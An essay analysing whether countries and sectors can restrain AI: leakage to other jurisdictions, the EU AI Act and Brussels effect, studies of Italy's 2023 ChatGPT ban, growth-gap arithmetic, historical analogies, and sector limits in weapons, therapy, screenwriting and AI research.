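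Companies hesitate to adopt AI for other reasons. *Emerging divides in the transition to artificial intelligence*, an OECD working paper, lists cost, a shortage of skills, and worries about law and data protection. Only the legal worries relate much to government restraint, and they may reflect confusion about the rules more than the rules themselves.

The United States has the money, the power supply and the best models, yet it ranks only 21st in AI use. In *Artificial intelligence grows but creates more and more inequality*, Trabucchi points to trust in AI, which a 2025 survey put at 32 percent in the United States and 67 percent in the United Arab Emirates. Many Americans may be limiting their own use of AI while their government urges them to use it more.

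France and Ireland are well ahead of the United States in Microsoft's figures on AI use, despite the European Union's stricter rules. Regulation has evidently not kept many Europeans from using chatbots, but the figures are weak evidence about deeper uses of AI. According to Forsal.pl's *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe?* (2026), Microsoft counts anyone who visited one of 19 AI tools even once in the period. A country where most people occasionally ask a chatbot a question would therefore rank above one where fewer people use AI but factories rely on it to operate.

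The estimates also rely mainly on data from Windows computers and Microsoft's own products. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that the estimates are less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China. Official Chinese figures are much higher than Microsoft's.

### When the activity moves away

Leakage is the movement of a restricted activity to places that don't restrict it. Suppose a country's rules prevent ten large training runs at home and companies carry out eight of them abroad. The leakage rate is 80 percent, and the world total falls by only two. If the eight move somewhere with weaker safety rules, the world could end up less safe.

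Governments have already limited data centers, usually to protect the electricity supply, so these limits are a good test. Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 and began again on a small scale in 2022. Developers built across the strait in Johor, Malaysia, which also had cheaper land and power. Chinese companies now rent much of their overseas computing capacity in Johor, so Singapore's limit helped create a site that the United States now worries about. Ireland's grid operator largely stopped accepting new data centers around Dublin in the early 2020s, when the industry was using about a fifth of the country's electricity.

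Local limits on data centers do little to restrain AI adoption, because people can use models that run in other countries. Singapore and Ireland have both imposed such limits, yet Singapore ranks second in the world in AI adoption and Ireland is close behind the leaders. Limits in the United States would do more to slow AI development, because it has about three quarters of the world's AI capacity. Other countries would need years to replace that capacity, and American export controls could stop them from getting the chips.

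American restrictions on releasing models had a different weakness, because they covered American models but exempted Chinese open-weight ones. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration reportedly considered acting against the Chinese models after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, but American technology companies strongly resisted.

AI activity can leak to countries without restraints even if no company moves. An American company that can't buy a restricted American model can download a Chinese one. Hugging Face did something similar when commercial models refused to analyze its attackers' logs, although those refusals came from the model providers' own safeguards. Chinese models' growing market share is weaker evidence of leakage because those models are also much cheaper.

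Still, the restrictions can give defenders time to prepare. If Chinese open-weight models are three months behind, Americans who switch to them have to wait about that long for the abilities that worried the government. After that, restricting the American model mostly hurts its maker. The government could extend the rules to businesses that offer Chinese models as a service, but it could do little about copies that people have already downloaded.

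### When the rules spread

Sometimes a strict rule spreads instead of driving activity away. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect" because companies around the world often follow European Union rules even where they don't have to. In her account, it depends on a large market, strict rules and a regulator able to enforce them. The rules must also cover something that can't easily move, such as consumers, and companies must find it cheaper to make one product for everyone than a separate version for Europe.

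Leakage and the Brussels effect can both happen in the same industry because a laboratory can move a training run to another country but must still follow European rules to sell to European customers. Rules about where companies may train models therefore tend to push training abroad, while rules about which models they may sell are more likely to spread.

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts an AI model on the European market, wherever the company is based. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP could pose a "systemic risk". Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, demand changes, restrict sales and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

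The EU's AI rules could spread easily. Training a frontier model is so expensive that developers will rarely make a separate one for Europe, so customers elsewhere get the same model that was tested for European regulators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice on these rules in 2025, while Meta refused. But it is hard to tell how much the law changed what companies do, because those that signed were already publishing safety policies and testing for dangerous abilities.

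Companies can restrict products by country more easily than they can restrict models. Google opened its Bard chatbot to users in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but did not launch it in the EU until July 13. Anthropic brought Claude to Europe in May 2024, about ten months after its public launch in the United States and Britain. Apple delayed its AI features on European iPhones by about six months, and Meta withheld some Llama models that process images. Most of these delays arose because the companies were worried mainly about European privacy or competition law, not the AI Act. In these cases Europeans usually waited less than a year, and the rules caused little leakage and had little influence elsewhere.

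The AI Act does not limit how fast AI improves, and it exempts models that a company uses only for research before release. Suppose the EU tried to set a worldwide speed limit by refusing to admit models from any developer that did not wait 90 days before using a much stronger model in its own research. A company that earned $5 billion a year in profit from Europe would probably comply if it expected the wait to cost it $1 billion. It would be more likely to leave if it thought that waiting would make it lose the lead in a market worth hundreds of billions. The Brussels effect is therefore strongest for rules that cost companies little, and a real slowdown would cost them a lot. Several large markets could form a club and set the same rule, so that a company would give up more profit by leaving.

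### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy came closest to testing what happens when one country restrains AI. On March 20, 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after discovering a fault that had let some users see other people's information. On March 31, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, saying the company had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models. OpenAI blocked users in Italy the same day and reopened the service there on April 28.

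Italy's ban is useful to economists because almost nobody expected it and it had nothing to do with how programmers or companies were performing. They could therefore compare the change in output in Italy with the change in similar countries over the same weeks. If output fell in Italy but not in France, the ban was a likely cause.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. In the first two business days of Italy's ChatGPT ban, Italians who listed an employer or other organization became about 50 percent less likely to release a finished version of their software, though releases then recovered. But releases are rare (about 2.4 percent of these users made one on a given day), and broader measures of output did not change significantly.

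They later replaced this study with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which compared more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over four working days before the ban and four after it. They found no significant effect on overall output, although Italians closed fewer "issues" (reports of bugs or requests for changes). Less experienced programmers were about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two working days after the ban, perhaps because they had been struggling to correct faulty code from ChatGPT, but this gain soon shrank.

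The longest study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), points the other way. It followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, including the whole ban. Italians' output fell by 6.4 percent during the ban and then returned to normal. Among the newest quarter of users, it fell by 15.2 percent and had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended. More experienced programmers' output did not change significantly.

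Bonabi and colleagues suggest that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied too short a period to capture the real effect. That can't be the whole explanation, because Bonabi and colleagues' own weekly figures show the largest drop in the first week, when Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall change. Bonabi and colleagues also counted how much people did each week, while Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether people did anything on a given day, which could miss a programmer who worked every day but produced less. The overall loss was probably small, but the evidence on beginners is too contradictory to rely on.

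Many Italians also got around the ban. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped within days, as did use of Tor, which hides users' locations. GitHub's coding assistant remained available, and so did Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model. The studies therefore measured the effects of losing one convenient product rather than all AI.

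Employees had fewer ways around Italy's ban because many companies forbid tools for bypassing it on their networks. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found that financial analysts in Italy used less AI during the ban and issued fewer profit forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies.

The effect on share prices looks much larger. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues estimated in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023) that shares of Italian companies whose work was most exposed to ChatGPT did about 9 percent worse than those of less exposed companies. Small and new companies suffered most. The Italian market as a whole did not change significantly, and the exposed shares did not noticeably rebound in the two months after ChatGPT returned.

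Lost work can't explain a fall of that size. A company that lost 6.4 percent of its output for four weeks would lose only about 0.5 percent of its output for the year, and a share price reflects many years of profit. If the estimate is right, investors were probably worried that Italy or the EU would restrict AI again. A brief ban might then do more damage by creating uncertainty than by interrupting work.

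Italy also won concessions from OpenAI. The company added age checks, let users object to the use of their data in training, and extended new privacy rights to people across Europe. Within a month, one country's regulator had changed a company's practice well beyond its own borders. The changes cost OpenAI little, as one would expect when the Brussels effect works.

A similar ban today would probably hurt much more. In 2023 programmers mostly asked ChatGPT for explanations and snippets of code, whereas models now write most of the code at some companies. But a month-long ban can't show what would happen over decades, when companies might adapt or leave and a small yearly loss could compound.

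### How far behind could a country fall?

Suppose two countries start with economies of the same size. One uses AI fully and grows by 5 percent a year, while the other restrains it and grows by 2 percent. After 20 years the first economy is 2.65 times its original size and the second is 1.49 times, so the first is about 1.8 times as large as the second. If the first had started at two thirds of the second's size, it would have overtaken the second after 14 years.

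The result depends heavily on how much growth AI adds. This table shows how many times larger the faster economy becomes if the restrained one grows by 2 percent a year:

| Growth with full use of AI | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 5% a year | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 10% a year | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| 30% a year | 11 | 128 |

Economists' estimates fall in very different rows of this table. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimated that AI would raise American productivity by no more than 0.66 percent in total over ten years. At that rate, a country that opted out for a decade would lose little. But Acemoglu based the estimate on what AI could do at the time, and today's models can do far more. In 2023 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu found it plausible that AI could speed up growth about tenfold, to roughly 30 percent a year, if it could broadly replace human labor.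 This is because companies could then expand their workforce by making more chips and robots. Erdil and Besiroglu were unsure how much regulation or physical bottlenecks would slow this growth.

Tom Davidson of Forethought takes the argument further in *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025). He suggests that a country might come to dominate the world economy without conquering anyone, because AI could make growth accelerate. A lead would then widen even if every country eventually followed the same path. For example, suppose a restrained country is always three years behind. If both economies grow by 5 percent a year, the leader's economy is 16 percent larger. At 30 percent, it is 2.2 times as large, and if both double every year, it is eight times as large. Davidson also considers whether the leader could claim resources in space before others reach them.

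Accelerating growth would require factories as well as software, and factories need minerals, energy, land and permission to build. The leading country might have to buy some of these from slower countries. A restrained country that owned scarce resources could share in the growth by charging more for them.

Trade would help in other ways. If AI made foreign medicines, machines and software cheaper, people in a restrained country could buy them without using AI. Discoveries also cross borders. In a 2004 review, the economist Wolfgang Keller reported that foreign technology accounts for 90 percent or more of productivity growth in most countries. A country that imported discoveries made with AI might grow faster than 2 percent, but it would miss the gains from using AI in its own offices and hospitals.

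The country could also lift its restrictions later. If it grew by 2 percent a year for ten years while its neighbor grew by 5 percent, the neighbor's economy would end up about a third larger. If the restrained country then adopted proven AI systems and grew by 8 percent a year for the next ten years, while its neighbor continued at 5 percent, it would almost close the gap. Late adopters can sometimes grow this fast because they avoid early mistakes and buy better equipment, but they need a supplier. In June 2026 a US government order cut off foreign users of Anthropic's best models, so a government planning to catch up later would be wise to keep access to open-weight models or to suppliers in more than one country.

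In the original example, people in the restrained country would still be almost 50 percent richer after 20 years. Some societies might reasonably accept slower growth in exchange for more secure jobs or closer human contact. But the richer neighbor could harm the restrained country more than falling behind would, particularly if the neighbor spent part of its extra wealth on weapons.

### Could a restrained society stay independent?

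The Amish, a Christian group of about 400,000 people in North America, show that a community can flourish beside a much more technological society. Each congregation decides which technologies to allow by considering whether they would weaken the community. Many let members ride in cars but not own them, or share a telephone outside the home. The Amish population doubles roughly every 20 years because families are large and most children choose to join the church.

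Amish rules on technology resemble a policy of selective adoption more than a ban. But the Amish are pacifists who don't have to defend a border, because the American armed forces do it. American courts protect their property and their right to leave school early, and their neighbors buy their goods and treat them in modern hospitals. A region or small state with a powerful and friendly protector might manage something similar, but a great power could not, because it would have no protector.

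Tokugawa Japan is a closer comparison because it was an independent state. Portuguese traders brought firearms to Japan in 1543, and Japanese gunsmiths soon made them in large numbers for the country's civil wars. After the Tokugawa shoguns took power in 1603, they strictly controlled gun making, and Japanese firearms improved little for two centuries. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) made the case famous.

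The title of Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* overstates what happened in Japan. Regional lords kept stocks of guns, and farmers used many thousands of them to scare animals away from crops. Japan's rulers limited and neglected firearms more than they gave them up. They could do this safely because they had ended the civil wars, and no foreign power was both willing and able to invade across the sea.

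That protection ended in 1853, when American warships arrived to demand trade. Japan had to sign unequal treaties, but it then imported foreign technology quickly enough to defeat Russia in 1905. This suggests that a country can adopt technology late and still catch up, though Japan was fortunate to have the time. Many other societies that met better-armed foreigners in the same century became colonies.

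A country that restrained AI today would be less protected by distance than countries were in the past, since foreign agents can attack its computers without crossing the sea. It would also have less time to catch up if its rivals' abilities grew within months. It would probably be safest if it restrained AI in ordinary life but used it for defense, or relied on an ally that used AI for defense. Relying on an ally would preserve its way of life but reduce its independence, because the ally could threaten to withdraw its protection. Using defensive AI would avoid this dependence only if the country could run the models itself and repair them when they failed. That would require its own chips, power supply and experts, even if most of its people never used AI.

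## Can some sectors restrain AI while others adopt it fully?

A country can restrain AI in some kinds of work while leaving it alone in others, and governments, professions and unions already do this. Such rules are easier to agree on than a general slowdown because each covers a narrow activity and an existing court or licensing board can often enforce it. They also leave everyone free to build stronger models. That helps explain how the United States and China could reach an understanding about AI in warfare in the same week that Trump rejected global AI regulation.

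### Human control of weapons

In 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement takes up one sentence in the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and includes no inspections or penalties. China's official summary also called for human control, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. In Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024), Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, says the agreement wasn't prompted by fear that either country was about to hand this decision to AI. Both sides therefore gave up very little.

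The lack of inspections matters less for a promise not to let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons than it would for a limit on training. A leader who broke the promise would lose control of the country's most dangerous weapons, so each side has a reason to keep it whatever the other does. The main exception is fear of a surprise attack that kills the leadership before it can respond. In the 1980s that fear led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter, a partly automatic system for ordering retaliation.

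The understanding of November 2026 is broader and vaguer. Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's state news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control, as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) points out. Neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. They also have not defined a "major" operation or how much a person must do, so an officer who approved 500 targets in a minute would arguably count as involved.

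Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories still needed to stay ahead. But military competition could make the understanding hard to keep, because removing people from decisions becomes more tempting as AI speeds up the rest of the process. Suppose planning a strike takes an hour, including 12 minutes for people to make decisions. If AI does the other 48 minutes of work ten times as fast, the process takes about 17 minutes, 12 of which are still spent on human decisions. Letting AI make those decisions too, at the same speed, would cut the total to six minutes.

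### Licenses and union contracts

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* took effect in August 2025, after legislators passed it unanimously, according to Open Minds' *Eyes on AI*. It allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy to the public. They can use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping notes, but if they record or transcribe a session, they need the client's written consent to use AI for notes or analysis. They may not let AI make therapeutic decisions, talk to clients as a therapist or detect emotions, and they must approve any treatment plan it drafts. The state's licensing department investigates suspected violations and can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

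The Act's stated purpose is to protect patients. A description quoted in Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois enacts act prohibiting AI therapy* (2025) adds the aim of protecting the jobs of thousands of mental health workers. Sector limits often have a political advantage because the workers they protect are already organized and want the rules to pass.

Older licensing laws restrain the use of AI in law and medicine, even though they don't mention it. American states generally allow only licensed lawyers to represent other people in court, and only licensed clinicians to prescribe drugs. Lawyers and doctors may use AI, but they are responsible for the result. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented.

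Licensing is easiest to enforce when the work has to pass through an institution that can refuse it. Judges can turn away a chatbot that tries to represent a client, and pharmacists can refuse its prescriptions, but people can seek therapy from a chatbot without going through any institution. Popular Science's *Illinois' ban on AI therapy won't stop people from asking chatbots* makes this objection to the Illinois law, at a time when many people cannot get an appointment with a professional. The law also exempts self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy, so it may be hard to apply to a general chatbot that people use as a therapist.

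Hollywood writers limited the use of AI through a contract rather than a law. In negotiations before their 2023 strike, the Writers Guild of America (WGA) proposed that AI should not write or rewrite scripts. The studios refused and offered annual meetings about technology, according to Vice's *The Hollywood writers strike is over and yes studios can use AI*. The settlement left studios free to generate scripts but made doing so less profitable. If a studio gives a writer an AI-generated screenplay, it must pay for a first draft rather than a cheaper rewrite, as the WGA's *Know Your Rights* explains. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees, but studios can't require it, according to LAist's *Writers say AI terms in WGA deal set guardrails for the industry*.

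The next contract runs until May 2030 and keeps these terms. According to the WGA's summary, studios must also notify the union in writing if they license scripts to train a commercial generative model. The union can then ask to discuss payment for the writers, which is weaker than a right to refuse. Arbitrators hear claims that a studio has broken the contract. But the contract binds only the companies that signed it, so it would protect writers much less if audiences moved to AI-made videos from other companies.

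### Which industries use AI most?

The Census Bureau regularly asks American businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 25.0 percent now say yes. The table adds May figures from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) and an early autumn figure from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

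| Industry | Businesses using AI | All US businesses at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and publishing | Above 60% | 25.0% |
| Information (includes computing and publishing) | 39.7% | 19.8% |
| Finance and insurance | 33.9% | 19.8% |
| Health care and social assistance | 27.6% | 24.6% |
| Retail | About 14% | 19.8% |

Rules on AI explain little of the difference in AI use between sectors. Health care is among the most heavily licensed industries, yet its AI use is slightly above average, while retail needs few licenses and is well below average. Since November 2025 the survey has counted AI use in any business function, so a clinic that uses AI only for billing counts as much as one that uses it to help diagnose patients. A sector can therefore restrain AI in its most important work and still report a high rate of use.

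### How the slowest work limits the rest

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and AI makes 80 hours of that work ten times faster. Those 80 hours shrink to 8 and the other 20 stay the same, so the project takes 28 hours, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 hours, so it could never be more than five times as fast.

If *s* is the share of the work that does not change and AI does the rest *k* times as fast, the whole becomes 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*) times as fast:

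| Share of work that does not change | AI does the rest 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

The same arithmetic applies to an economy in which people want goods and services in fixed proportions and workers can change jobs. In the 20 percent case, the restrained sector would end up employing 20 of every 28 workers, or 71 percent. Licensing could prevent this shift, because it also limits who can do the work. If nobody could join the restrained sector, its output would stay the same, and people who insisted on fixed proportions would gain nothing from faster work elsewhere. Real people would buy more of whatever became cheaper, so the loss would be smaller. Still, a sector that restrains AI does much less harm to the rest of the economy if it trains more people to do its work.

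In 1967, the economist William Baumol described how rising productivity in one sector raises prices in others. Employers in the other sectors have to raise wages too, or their workers will leave. Suppose an hour of therapy costs as much as an hour of programming. If AI makes programmers ten times as productive, the price of an hour of therapy will buy ten times as much software as before. Therapy has become more expensive compared with almost everything else, although therapists work exactly as they did.

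This "cost disease" doesn't necessarily make anyone poorer. A session still takes an hour of a therapist's time, so people whose pay has kept up with therapists' pay can afford as many sessions as before. People who have lost their jobs to AI might not be able to afford as many.

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, build Baumol's idea into a model of the whole economy. Machines make the automated goods, people make the others, and neither kind is a good substitute for the other. Spending on automated goods, divided by spending on everything else, equals

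(*β*/(1 − *β*))^(1 − *ρ*) × (*K*/*L*)^*ρ*

Here *β* is the fraction of goods that are automated, *K* is the amount of machinery and *L* is the number of workers. The number *ρ* is negative, and the further it is below zero, the harder it is to replace one good with another. Automating more goods raises the share of spending that goes to automated goods, but adding machines lowers that share because automated goods get cheaper faster than people buy more of them.

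For example, suppose 80 percent of goods are automated, *ρ* is −1, and people spend half their money on automated goods. If the amount of machinery then grows tenfold, automated goods fall to 9 percent of spending. Total output rises by only about 80 percent, and no amount of extra machinery could double it. In one scenario that Aghion and colleagues examine, growth continues because people automate a constant share of the remaining work every year. Permanent limits on AI would eventually end that source of growth.

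In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate how much growth such limits might have prevented in the past. If American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87 percent of their productivity growth up to 2023, even though existing machines kept improving. The figure is rough because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to identify which tasks businesses had automated. A freeze on all new automation is also far more drastic than a limit on one profession. If therapy and screenwriting together made up 1 percent of the economy's work, keeping AI out of them would limit the speedup to a factor of 100. Health care is nearly a fifth of the American economy, so keeping AI out of all of it would reduce the possible speedup much more.

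The same model suggests that sector limits could prevent the fastest growth that some economists expect. In the more extreme of its two scenarios, the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, and growth explodes around 2060, but only once machines do the last essential tasks. *GATE* (2025), another model of AI and growth, does not yet include rules that restrict automation in particular occupations, but lists them as a possible addition. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor thinks Jones exaggerates these bottlenecks and expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. That disagreement is partly about how soon AI can do the remaining work, and it does not settle what would happen if the law kept people in essential jobs after AI could do them.

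### Will restrained sectors stay closed?

Patients, insurers and governments have more reason to open a sector to AI as its services become more expensive. They have even more reason if AI gets better at the work it is barred from doing, because a rule that once protected patients may then deny them good advice. In January 2026 Utah began a trial in which an AI system can renew some routine prescriptions. Renewals are a cautious place to start because a clinician has already chosen the drug.

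Professionals will have more reason to resist, since their incomes will depend increasingly on the rules. Cost disease will increase the pressure on both sides, but we can't predict from it which side will win. A rule may last longest where people value the human being as well as the result, as many do with therapists and some do with writers.

Some workers will use AI without waiting for permission. The law firm Jones Walker surveyed 125 construction executives and managers, and 62 percent reported unauthorized use of AI with project or company information in the past year, according to Contractor's *Construction AI Adoption Outpaces Governance and Cybersecurity Controls*. Jones Walker advises companies on AI rules, so it has a financial interest in the problem. Only 47 percent of those surveyed had a written policy, so some employees may not have known their use was unauthorized.

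The gap between worker and business reports of AI use in finance is weaker evidence of unofficial use. About 63 percent of finance workers say they use generative AI on the job, while roughly 30 percent of finance businesses report using AI, according to FindKnowDo's *Federal Reserve Board Tracks U.S. AI Adoption Rates*. Firm size could account for much of this gap, because large firms adopt AI more often and employ more people. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) finds that 18 percent of American firms use AI in a business function, but that the figure rises to 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees.

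### What sector rules leave untouched

A sector that restrains its use of AI is still exposed to how others use it. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that weak links may delay the benefits of AI but speed up its dangers, because an attacker needs to break only one of them. For example, someone could use a model that is superhuman at programming to hack the financial system. Banks that avoided AI would still face that attack, and would have fewer tools to stop it. Sector limits should therefore usually allow defensive uses, as should the rules of a country that restrains AI.

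These limits also do almost nothing to slow frontier AI. Illinois restricts what therapists and companies may offer the public but does not restrict building models. The writers' contract mentions training, but studios can still license scripts for it. Closing a large sector to AI might reduce AI companies' income and so their spending on new models. But they would still have customers in every other sector, and many investors are investing because of what future models might do.

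AI research is the one sector where such a rule could have a large effect. If people had to keep doing 20 percent of the work of developing each new model, AI could make development at most five times as fast. Reserving half the work for people would limit the speedup to a factor of two, about what METR thinks Anthropic has already experienced. Companies could weaken the limit by hiring more researchers, and inspectors would need access to internal records to check whether people or AI had done the work. The United States and China would also have to give up some of the speed they hope will keep them ahead, which the limits on AI in therapy, screenwriting and nuclear launches did not require.
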